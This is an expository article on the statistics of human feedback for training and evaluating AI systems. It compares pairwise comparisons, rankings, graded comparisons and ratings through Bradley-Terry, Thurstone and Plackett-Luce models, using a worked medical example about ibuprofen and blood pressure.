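# Pairwise comparisons, rankings and ratings as expert feedback: how much each tells and how reliably people give it

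## The kinds of judgement an evaluator can be asked for

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, people compare or grade a model's answers, and training on these judgements makes the kind of answer they favoured more likely. Developers also use similar judgements to evaluate finished systems. The judges may be crowd workers, trained annotators or specialists such as physicians, and "expert" in this setting covers all of them.

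An evaluator can be asked to pick the better of two answers, put several in order, say how much better one is than another, or grade each answer alone. More detailed judgements can each give more information, but only if people can supply the detail consistently.

### One medical question, five records

Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and a physician judges four answers from the system. Answer W correctly warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken several common blood-pressure drugs, offers paracetamol as an alternative, and suggests talking to a pharmacist. Answer X gives only the warning. Answer Y is one line of advice to see a doctor. Answer Z is a warm, confident paragraph saying that ibuprofen is harmless.

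| Form | What the physician records | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | W is better than X | The size of the gap; whether either answer is any good |
| Full ranking | W, X, Y, Z | The size of every gap; where acceptable answers end |
| Graded comparison | W is slightly better than X | Whether either answer is any good |
| Ordered grade | W: A, X: B, Y: C, Z: E | The distance between grades; order within a grade |
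| Numeric rating | W: 90, X: 80, Y: 50, Z: 5 | How this physician uses the scale |

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator judges which of two items is better, but not by how much. A preference between two sound answers therefore looks the same in the data as a preference for an unhelpful answer over a dangerous one. Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

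A full ranking orders all the items from best to worst. The physician's ranking of four answers implies six pairwise comparisons, and analysts often split it into these, which is called rank breaking. The ranking doesn't show that the drop from Y to Z matters more than the drop from W to X.

In a graded comparison, the evaluator chooses between two options and also records how much better the chosen one is. Lambert describes a common five-step scale from "first much better" through a tie to "second much better", and an eight-step scale with no midpoint, so the evaluator must choose. The physician can now record that Y is much better than Z but that W is only slightly better than X.

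Ordered grades and numeric ratings apply to one item at a time. A grade comes from an ordered set such as A to E, with no stated distance between the labels. A numeric rating comes from a scale on which the distances between numbers are meant to show how much items differ. In the table, the gap between Y and Z (45 points) is four and a half times the gap between W and X (10 points). Information about order alone is called ordinal, and information that also includes the size of differences is called cardinal.

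The cardinal claim holds only if the physician uses the numbers evenly. A colleague with the same opinions who never goes above 70 would give different scores, and so might the same physician at the end of a long shift. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) make this point in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* about all judgements of a single item, where the evaluator has no built-in reference and must stay consistent without one. In a comparison, the other item serves as the reference, but the result holds only relative to that item.

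### The latent score and three models of it

To relate pairwise comparisons, rankings and ratings to one another, statisticians assume that each answer has a latent score, an unobserved measure of its quality. They treat the judgements as noisy evidence of these scores and use them to estimate the scores.

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone concluded that the perceived quality of a thing fluctuates around a typical value. On each occasion the item that happens to look better at that moment wins. In the simplest version, Case V, the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, are equally wide for every item and are independent of each other. Then

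u(W) − u(X) = √2 × z

where u is the latent score, in units of the width (standard deviation) of the fluctuation, and z is the point on the standard normal curve that has W's share of wins below it. If W beats X in two thirds of comparisons, z is 0.43 and the distance between them is 0.61.

The distance here comes entirely from how often the evaluator reverses a preference, because a single comparison doesn't show how much better one item is. If the physician prefers W to Z every time, z has no finite value, and the data look the same whether the gap is large or enormous. Thurstone considered Case V suitable for rather coarse scaling, because real items may differ in how much their perceived quality fluctuates.

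The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a different curve. Each item has a positive strength s, and

P(W beats X) = s(W) / (s(W) + s(X))

If the four answers have strengths 6, 3, 2 and 1, W beats X with probability 6/9, or two thirds, and beats Z with probability 6/7. If r is the natural logarithm of s, the same formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(r(W) − r(X))), a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in latent scores. That difference is 0.69 for W and X, while the same share of wins gives a difference of 0.61 on Thurstone's scale. The units differ, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the fitted models are usually very similar. The paper traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it for chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

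Under this model, odds multiply. If W beats X at 2 to 1 and X beats Z at 3 to 1, W must beat Z at 6 to 1, so an analyst can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which no taster compared the third version with the fourth. Their fitted strengths were 0.229 and 0.143, which give the third a 62% chance of being preferred to the fourth. Bradley tested the model's fit and found no reason to doubt the model.

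In another of Bradley's examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, the second taster in 7 of 10. In the pooled data the diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20 and look nearly equal, which doesn't describe either taster's preferences well. Real differences of preference between evaluators are called heterogeneity, and a single latent score per item cannot represent them. Thurstone had foreseen this problem and thought it safe to pool judgements from a group only if its members were not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items.

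The usual model for full rankings is Plackett–Luce. It is based on the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. The chance of picking an item from any set is then its strength divided by the total strength of all the items in the set. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes how this extends to a ranking, which is treated as a series of such choices in which the evaluator picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on.

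P(W, X, Y, Z) = s(W) / (s(W) + s(X) + s(Y) + s(Z)) × s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y) + s(Z)) × s(Y) / (s(Y) + s(Z))

With strengths 6, 3, 2 and 1, this probability is 6/12 × 3/6 × 2/3, or one sixth. This order is the most likely of the 24 possible, but an evaluator who behaves as the model describes would still produce a different one five times in six. With only two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

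The Plackett–Luce model is also named after Plackett, whose paper *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) covers probability distributions over all the orders of a set of objects, with applications that included election votes. Plackett's general scheme allows up to 23 free parameters for four objects. The Plackett–Luce model has three, since only the ratios of the four strengths matter, but it needs strong assumptions to use so few.

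Luce's axiom is one of them. Suppose a physician choosing between W and Y picks Y a quarter of the time. If we add a near copy of W with the same strength, the axiom implies that Y's chance of coming first drops to 1 in 7, although the physician has no obvious reason to choose Y less often. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions but expected problems with complex ones, where people sort the options into groups before they choose. A ranking also needs an assumption about how people build it. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, note that the Plackett–Luce form follows from the choice axiom together with a separate "Ranking Postulate". A physician who rules out the dangerous answer first and works upwards follows a different procedure, so the formula may not describe the resulting ranking.

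### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF needs scores for answers that no human has seen, and a reward model supplies them. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, r, for a question together with an answer. They feed it the chosen and the rejected answer from each human comparison and adjust its weights to reduce

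loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

The expression in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the human actually made. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training mostly corrects the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Adding 100 to every score for a question changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. Once the reward model is trained, the assistant in training writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point.

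The physician in this process gave only the order of the answers, but the training algorithm uses the size of the gaps between their scores. An answer that scores far above average generally gets a stronger push than one that scores slightly above it. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that fitting a reward function to predict comparisons and then using it to train behaviour is a mismatch that can lead to worse behaviour than the feedback would allow. Whether the gaps between scores mean anything depends on whether comparisons contain cardinal information, that is, information about how much better one answer is than another.

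### Information, reliability and validity

Studies of feedback formats measure quality in different ways, one of which is the information in each judgement, counted in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A pairwise comparison holds at most 1 bit, a five-step graded comparison 2.3, a ranking of four answers 4.6, and a set of four answers each graded from A to E 9.3. Noise quickly reduces these amounts. If an evaluator picks the better of two equally likely candidates only two times in three, the comparison conveys about 0.08 of a bit. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that rankings can convey more than pairwise comparisons but take more effort, while comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings but convey little information per label.

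Reliability is consistency. Inter-rater agreement is how far different evaluators agree with each other, and intra-rater agreement is how far one evaluator agrees with himself or herself when the same item comes round again. A raw percentage can flatter both. Suppose two physicians each mark 90 of 100 answers as acceptable and agree on 84 of them. Had they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

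kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When evaluators agree 84% of the time and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The same 84% agreement on pairwise comparisons that split evenly between the two options, where chance agreement is 50%, gives a kappa of 0.68. For ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats an A against an E as a worse disagreement than an A against a B.

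Rankings need a different measure of agreement. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If one physician ranks the answers W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, W, Y, Z, they agree on five of the six pairs and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau would also be 0.67 if the second physician had swapped Y and Z instead, although putting the dangerous answer (Z) above the harmless one (Y) is a far worse disagreement medically.

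Validity is agreement with a known truth, such as an established drug interaction. High reliability does not guarantee it. Five crowd workers with no medical training might all give the same ranking, with Z first because it is fluent and reassuring, and repeat it a week later. Every tau would then be 1, both between workers and within each of them, even though Z is the answer that could harm the patient. This is a practical danger because evaluators share leanings that raise agreement scores. Lambert lists several, including preferences for longer answers, for certain formatting and for agreement with the user's own beliefs.

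Independent mistakes are easier to correct than shared ones. If five evaluators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict on a pair is right 84% of the time, and adding more evaluators would raise that figure. Adding evaluators who share a misconception doesn't correct it. A study that reports only agreement therefore can't show whether a format helped people judge better or led them to make the same mistake.

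The choice between formats depends on three questions. Does the physician's ranking of four answers give more information about their latent scores than pairwise comparisons do? Could an analyst who knows only that Z loses to Y recover the grades from enough comparisons, and so learn that Z deserves an E? And can people give rankings, degrees and grades reliably enough for the extra detail to be more than noise?

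## Theory: what a full ranking adds to pairwise comparisons

A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a physician who ranks nine answers orders 36 pairs. These carry less information than 36 separate judgements because some follow from others. If W ranks above X and X above Y, then W must rank above Y. Judging the six pairs among four answers separately can produce 64 patterns, of which only 24 correspond to a ranking. For nine answers, there are about 69 billion patterns and 362,880 rankings. A ranking therefore carries at most log2(K!) bits, which for nine answers is 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per implied pair.

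The bit count is an upper bound, and it doesn't measure how precisely the data determine the latent scores, which is what a developer mostly cares about. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure that precision.

### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison carries p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between two latent scores, where p is the chance that the first item wins. That comes to 0.25 for an even match, 0.22 if one item wins two times in three, and 0.01 if it wins 99 times in 100, since a result that everyone expected hardly moves the estimate. Information from independent comparisons adds up. By a theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate is never smaller than 1 divided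 by the total. A hundred comparisons of two evenly matched answers give 25 units, so the estimated difference has a standard error of at least 0.2. (The latent scores of W and X differed by 0.69.)

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derived the bound for rankings under the Plackett–Luce model. For answers of nearly equal quality the calculation is short. A ranking in this model is a series of picks, and the information in the picks adds up. When m near-equal answers remain, each has a 1/m chance of being the next pick, and the pick carries (1/m)(1 − 1/m) units of information about each answer's score. Over all m answers that makes 1 − 1/m. In a ranking of four, the successive picks contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, or 1.92 in total. A pairwise comparison, counted in the same way, contributes 1/2, so the ranking is worth 3.8 comparisons. In general

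worth of one ranking = 2 × (K − H_K) independent comparisons

where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K. The exchange rate assumes that the separate comparisons would be spread evenly over the same answers.

| Answers ranked | Implied pairs | Bits, at most | Worth in independent comparisons | Answers read in those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 |

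Ranking mainly reduces how much evaluators have to read. To match one ranking of nine answers, they would have to read about 25 answers in separate pairs. Each answer read in a separate pair is worth half a comparison, while each answer added to a long list is worth nearly two, so the saving per answer read approaches a factor of four as the list grows.

Hajek and colleagues found the same factor in simulation. They generated rankings of 1,024 items, cut each one into shorter rankings while keeping the total number of items read the same, and estimated the scores from the pieces. Going from full lists down to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all the items had equal scores, and about sixfold when the scores were spread so widely that the best item would beat the worst 98% of the time. Rankings seem to gain a little more where quality varies, probably because the results of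 many randomly chosen pairs are then easy to predict. The four answers with strengths 6, 3, 2 and 1 also show a slightly larger gain. Dividing the total information in their ranking by that of an average pair gives 4.1 comparisons instead of 3.8.

The simulation also compared estimates from rankings with those of an imaginary observer who sees the evaluator's momentary impression of each item as a number. With long lists and plenty of data, the estimates from rankings came close to the best accuracy that observer could achieve. Under this model, then, recording only the order loses almost nothing if the list is long enough.

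The gain can also occur when people's scores differ. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) studied evaluators whose tastes differ but depend on a few common factors, such as price and quality. When each evaluator ranks k items in full, the sample needed for a given accuracy shrinks by a factor of about k.

These figures are all based on the assumption that people judge each answer as carefully in a list of nine as in a pair, which may well be false. Suppose an evaluator who sees two answers alone picks the better one two times in three. If judging them in a list of nine lowers that to about 60%, the ranking gives no more information per answer read than separate pairs do. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, restrict their theory to short lists because people may judge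 long ones less carefully. They cite psychological work on the limits of memory, including a recommendation to ask about no more than seven options at once.

Ranking also takes more decisions than the table suggests. Sorting nine answers by comparing two at a time takes at least 19 decisions in the worst case, however well the person chooses the pairs, and the resulting ranking is as informative as 12.3 independent comparisons. Ranking is therefore efficient if reading is the slow part, as it would be with long medical answers, but much less attractive if the answers are short and hard to choose between.

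### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many training programs accept only pairs, so developers often split rankings into pairs (rank breaking), as OpenAI did with its labellers' rankings for InstructGPT. Whether this is legitimate depends on how the pairs inside a ranking relate to pairs that people judge separately.

Under the Plackett–Luce model, one item has the same probability of placing above another in a ranking as of beating it in a direct comparison. If X has strength 3 and Z has strength 1, X places above Z in 75% of rankings, whatever else is in the list, and wins 75% of direct comparisons. Han and Xu (2023) call this property internal consistency in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*. However, the six pairs from a ranking of four items are not independent. If the physician overrates X, X can win several of its pairs because of that one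 error.

An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs as though they were independent is therefore using a wrong model. Han and Xu show that the best-fitting version of it still has the true scores. The method in effect chooses scores that make each item's predicted average rank equal its observed average rank, and dependence between the pairs doesn't shift an average.

Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reward models, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. They compare an estimator that uses each ranking whole with one that splits it into all its pairs. Both converge on the true weights as data accumulate, but the split version has a larger variance in large samples. Their guarantees for limited data look better for the split version, which they attribute to a loose proof for the other. By their variance formula, when answers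 are nearly equal, a ranking of four is worth 3.8 comparisons if used whole and 3.6 if split. For a ranking of nine, the figures are 12.3 and 10.8.

That is a small drawback. False precision is a bigger problem, because a program that treats the 36 pairs from each nine-answer ranking as independent will report standard errors about 1.8 times too small. This matters if a developer uses the scores to decide whether one system is really better than another.

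A more cautious way to split the ranking is to take only pairs that share no item. Nine answers give four such pairs, with one answer left over, and under the Plackett–Luce model these pairs are independent. But four comparisons carry only a third of the information in the full ranking. Hajek and colleagues prove that both ways of splitting are nearly optimal, in the sense that the total amount of ranking needed to estimate n scores grows roughly as n log n, and no method could improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Such guarantees ignore constant factors, so two methods can both be nearly optimal even if one has three times the labelling cost of the other.

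Splitting rankings sometimes makes computation easier, too. Finding the best-fitting scores from whole rankings is easy, but Han and Xu's formula for the uncertainty of those scores requires going through every possible order of the list. They avoided the whole-ranking estimator for a set of horse races with 14 runners, which have 87 billion possible orders.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that naively splitting partial orderings, in which the evaluator leaves some items unordered, can produce inconsistent estimates, meaning estimates that stay wrong however much data arrives. This does not contradict the results above, which concern full rankings.

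For example, suppose answers X, Y and Z have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the physician names only the worst. If that is Z, the record implies that X beats Z and Y beats Z, but leaves X and Y unordered. Under the Plackett–Luce model, Z comes last 58% of the time and X comes last 15% of the time. The data compare X and Z only in those cases, so X seems to beat Z about 80% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. More data would make the analyst more confident in the 80% figure without correcting it. If the physician names the best answer instead, the choice is X 50% of the time and Z 17%, which gives the correct ratio of 3 to 1.

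Khetan and Oh's rule for avoiding the bias uses separators. A separator is an item whose place relative to every other item is known, with at least one item below it. The analyst may compare a separator with all the items below it, provided that these comparisons get equal weight. The best of three answers is a separator, but the worst is not, because nothing lies below it. A record of only worst answers therefore contains no pairs that the analyst can safely use. In a full ranking, every item except the last is a separator, and together they produce all the implied pairs. Naive splitting of full rankings therefore obeys the rule, so the rule does not conflict with Hajek and colleagues or with Zhu and colleagues.

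The rule leaves some freedom in how much weight each separator gets. Weighting all pairs equally gives the early picks too much influence, because the top answer of nine forms a pair with each of the eight answers below it, while the eighth answer forms only one such pair. Khetan and Oh propose dividing each pair's weight by the number of items below the separator. When they simulated evaluators who each ordered the top few of 128 items, this version did as well as an estimator that used the records without splitting them into pairs. When the answers are nearly equal, a nine-answer ranking split into pairs is worth 11.9 comparisons with this weighting, up from 10.8 with equal weights.

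Two other simulation results matter in practice. When data are scarce, an inconsistent method can have a smaller error than a consistent one because its estimates vary less, so its bias matters most to developers with a lot of data. When evaluators rank only the top of a list, the weak items are poorly estimated because they seldom appear there. A developer who most wants to know how bad answer Z is would do better to have evaluators rank the whole list.

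### If the Plackett–Luce model is wrong

Khetan and Oh's weights are tuned to one model of how people rank. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, studied others, including Thurstone's, in which the noise follows a normal curve. For any symmetric noise of this kind, they advise using every pair with equal weight. Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, had already found a general condition under which no other way of splitting a ranking into pairs is consistent.

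Suppose the evaluator forms one noisy impression of each answer and then sorts the answers by impression. X ranks above Z whenever the impression of X is higher, regardless of the rest of the list. Counting all pairs equally includes every such case. A method that gives more weight to some positions in the list gives extra weight to cases where an answer made an unusually good or bad impression. This is harmless if the noise has the Plackett–Luce shape and the analyst follows the separator rule, but generally not if the noise has another shape.

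Equal weighting also works for some evaluators who don't rank from the top down. One example is the earlier physician who rules out the worst answer first and works upwards, with the chance of eliminating an answer inversely proportional to its strength. With strengths 3, 2 and 1, this physician puts X above Z in 75% of rankings, just as a top-down evaluator would, and the other pairs match too. But X finishes first 53% of the time instead of 50%. Splitting the rankings into equally weighted pairs recovers the right scores for both kinds of physician, while fitting the Plackett–Luce formula to the whole rankings gives slightly wrong scores for the one who works upwards, even with unlimited data. By the previous calculation, equal weighting loses about an eighth of the information in a nine-answer ranking, but it depends less on how people rank.

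No way of splitting a ranking into pairs helps if the list itself changes the evaluator's opinion. A dangerous answer may make an unhelpful one look better than a good answer would. In that case the evaluator compares X and Y differently when the list includes Z than when they appear alone, so pairs from a ranking aren't interchangeable with pairs collected separately.

### What pairs lose when people differ

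So far, all evaluators have shared the same latent scores, except in Negahban and colleagues' study. Now suppose evaluators choose among three answers, A, B and C, and fall into two equal groups with opposite preferences.

| Evaluators | A over B | B over C | A over C | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half rank A, C, B and half B, C, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | A 50%, B 50% |
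| All choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | One third each |

The pairwise shares are identical in these populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons could tell them apart. Yet a developer would want to treat them differently. If half the evaluators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them in reverse, B is a compromise that nobody puts last. If half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, then half the evaluators think B is the worst, and C is the compromise. If everyone chooses at random, it doesn't matter which answer the system gives.

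Pairwise comparisons supply too few numbers to describe fully how a population ranks a set of items. Three items have six possible orders, so describing how people divide among them takes five numbers, and pairs supply three. For nine items, it takes 362,879 numbers, and pairs supply 36. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a version of this problem, namely whether a split vote on a pair reflects lasting differences between people or near-ties hidden by a forced choice. Pairwise shares alone can't distinguish the two, as the table's last row shows.

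Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, treat the problem in a form closer to RLHF. They assume that each answer has measurable features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and that each evaluator gives each feature a personal weight. An evaluator's latent score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features, and choices follow the usual logistic formula. The question is whether the distribution of weights across the population is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

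If each evaluator judges a single pair, the distribution of weights across the population cannot be identified from the comparisons. In the proof, half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. For any pair, the chance that someone in one half prefers the first answer and the chance that someone in the other half does add up to 1, so the overall share is always 50%, whatever the weights. A population sharply divided over length therefore produces the same data as one mildly divided over tone.

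If each evaluator picks the best of three answers, the distribution becomes identifiable. Chidambaram and colleagues take this theorem from econometrics, where Fox and co-workers proved it in 2012 for models of consumer choice. Suppose the three answers are short, medium and long but otherwise alike, and half the evaluators like length as much as the other half dislike it. If each step in length changes the latent score by 2 points, evaluators pick the medium answer only 12% of the time, because each group prefers one of the extremes. If nobody cares about length, they pick it a third of the time. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, because every pair splits evenly in both.

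The theorem assumes that extreme weights are not too common, that the answers shown vary enough in every relevant feature, and that the answers an evaluator sees don't depend on that evaluator's tastes. The last condition would fail if people judged replies to their own questions and people with different tastes asked different questions. The proof covers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. It also assumes an unlimited number of evaluators and doesn't show how many choices a developer would need.

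Chidambaram and colleagues ran a small test with simulated evaluators. They took phrases that researchers had scored for personality traits, invented three types of evaluator, two of them with exactly opposite tastes, and generated one choice per evaluator. An algorithm then sorted the evaluators into types and trained a separate model for each. When each evaluator chose the best of three options, the best model for each of the two opposed types agreed with that type's preferences 58% of the time. When each chose between two options, the figures were 52% and 55%. For the third type, pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Models trained on plentiful data with the types already known reached 71% to 77%.

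The result for the opposed types is in the predicted direction, but the effect is small and has another possible explanation. A choice among three options can carry up to 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two, so best-of-three data would probably help somewhat even if identifiability were not an issue. A fairer test would have given the algorithm more pairs to make up for this difference. No person ranked or chose anything in this experiment either, so it doesn't test whether people choose among three answers as reliably as between two.

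Pairs can still be used to study disagreement, because the impossibility result applies only when each evaluator judges a single pair. If the same evaluator judges many varied pairs and the developer records who judged what, that evaluator's weights can be identified from pairs alone. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of pairs per person must grow with the number of features, which makes this impractical for a reward model with thousands of features. For a population of only two groups, Negahban and colleagues cite a result showing that the shares of every possible order of two and three items are enough to identify a mixture of two Plackett–Luce models.

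Developers can safely split rankings into pairs (rank breaking) to estimate scores that all evaluators share. But this discards what a ranking can show about differences between evaluators, unless each pair keeps a label linking it to its evaluator. For example, splitting the ranking A, B, C and its reverse into anonymous pairs gives one vote each way on every pair, which removes the evidence of two opposed groups. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even the average of the evaluators' scores can't be learned from anonymous preferences.

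### Cycles

Separate comparisons can also record preferences that form a cycle, which a ranking can't. A physician comparing three versions of a medical answer, each a little longer and more complete than the last, may prefer the short version to the medium one and the medium to the long one, because each time the extra detail isn't worth the extra length. The same physician may still prefer the long version to the short one, because the difference in completeness between those two is too big to ignore. To give a ranking, the physician would have to contradict at least one of these preferences, and readers couldn't tell from the ranking that this had happened.

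Cycles can also arise in a group whose members are all consistent. If a third of evaluators rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. An analyst can find this kind of cycle in a set of rankings by counting the implied pairs. Neither kind of cycle fits a single latent score per item. The Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C equal scores here and predicts an even split on every pair, when each actual split is two to one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews methods from voting theory that work directly on the pairwise results. One looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority. This example has none, and alternatives include counting each option's victories (Copeland's method) or choosing at random with carefully set probabilities (maximal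 lotteries).

If every evaluator judges only one pair, a majority cycle could come from three groups, each with its own consistent ranking, or from many people who each have cyclic preferences. To tell these apart, the same person has to judge all three pairs, preferably at different times so that they don't remember their earlier choices and make later ones consistent with them.

Chance alone produces many cycles. With independent noise, a quarter of all triples are cycles when the three answers are equally good, and a fifth are when their strengths are 3, 2 and 1. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond noise. But the Bradley–Terry model also implies that cycles in the two possible directions are equally common, whatever the strengths. If a physician repeatedly prefers short answers to medium ones, medium to long and long to short, and hardly ever the reverse, noise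 is no longer a good explanation.

The same check can show whether an evaluator is careless. Someone who clicks at random will produce cycles in about a quarter of triples, while a careful judge of clearly different answers will produce very few. A ranking can't be checked this way, because a random order of nine answers is as free of contradictions as an expert's. The redundant pairs add little information about the latent scores, but they make carelessness detectable if the evaluator judges each pair separately.

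## Theory: whether grades can be recovered from pairwise comparisons

To turn pairwise comparisons into grades, an analyst has to work out both how far apart the answers are and where on the scale an answer stops being acceptable.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the distances come from how often evaluators choose the weaker answer. If W beats X in a share p of comparisons, the gap between their latent scores is

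r(W) − r(X) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose physicians prefer W to X 73% of the time and X to Y 88% of the time. The gaps are 1 and 2, so W is 3 above Y, and the model predicts that physicians will prefer W to Y 95% of the time. If they then compare W with Y directly and the result is close to 95%, the analyst has some reason to treat the numbers as distances. A result of 80% would mean that the two gaps don't sum to the gap between W and Y.

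### What the distances depend on

Estimating a win rate requires repeated judgements of the same two answers, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that preference datasets typically contain only one. A reward model partly gets around this by pooling similar pairs. If answers with a safety warning beat answers without one in 73% of a thousand different pairs, the model can learn that a warning is worth about 1 unit of reward. But that is an average across warnings, and a particular warning may matter far more.

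The comparisons also have to be connected, so that a chain of them links any two answers. If physicians compare W only with X, and Y only with Z, the results can't show how far the first pair is above the second. Chains are also the practical way to measure a large gap. An answer that is 6 units better than another loses about 1 comparison in 400. In 600 direct comparisons there is a 23% chance that the better answer never loses, in which case the estimated gap is infinite. If the analyst instead divides the 600 comparisons among three steps of 2 units each, through two intermediate answers, the standard error of the total gap is about 0.4 units.

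Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend connectivity to reward models, where it measures how tightly the training comparisons constrain the differences the model will later have to judge. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same general-purpose questions. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test questions, and the models trained on them were 74% and 75% accurate. A third dataset had smaller gaps between scores but the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The dataset that the test questions came from did best, at 82%. With only four datasets, a mismatch in subject matter explains the results about as well as connectivity does.

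The assumed shape of the noise matters mostly for large gaps. If the win rates across two neighbouring gaps are 73% and 88%, Bradley–Terry's logistic curve predicts a 95% win rate for the outer pair and Thurstone's normal curve predicts 96%, a difference that few studies could detect. But if both win rates are 95%, Bradley–Terry predicts one upset in about 360 comparisons of the outer pair, and Thurstone's model predicts one in about 2,000.

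Like Thurstone's method, this method needs evaluators who sometimes reverse a preference, since otherwise the estimated gaps are infinite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the same point about voting in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If choices are free of error, a strong preference looks the same as a slight one, but enough noisy choices by one person would reveal how much that person values each option, up to a constant.

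The unit of distance is therefore the evaluators' inconsistency. A second group of physicians with the same opinions but half the noise would prefer W to X 88% of the time instead of 73%. The gap would double from 1 to 2, although neither answer had changed.

### The missing zero point and how anchors restore it

Even perfectly measured distances between answers don't determine their grades. If the analyst sets Y at 0, X is at 2 and W is at 3. Z is at −3 if Y beats it 95% of the time. Adding the same number to all four values changes no prediction, as with a reward model's scores, so the same results could come from four excellent answers or from four that would all harm the patient.

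Anchors, which are answers whose grades are already known, can fix this. Suppose a panel of specialists has agreed that one anchor only just earns a B and another only just avoids an E. Physicians then compare the ungraded answers with these two. If X beats the borderline B 62% of the time, the boundary between B and C lies half a unit below X, at 1.5. If Y beats the other anchor 88% of the time, the boundary between D and E is at −2. So Z is an E, and W and X have each earned at least a B.

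These anchors don't settle whether W deserves an A, or whether Y is a C or a D. An analyst who assumed that all grades cover equal distances would put the boundary for an A at 3.25 and give W a B, but the comparisons don't support that assumption. Each of the four boundaries between the five grades needs its own anchor.

Anchors reduce the number of absolute judgements but don't eliminate them, because somebody has to grade the anchors. Placing an answer near a grade boundary also takes many comparisons. An answer half a unit above an anchor at the boundary beats that anchor only 62% of the time. After 10 comparisons with the anchor, the standard error of the answer's position is 0.65 units, which is more than its distance from the boundary. Reducing the error to 0.2 takes about 100 comparisons, whereas a grader would give the answer a single letter grade.

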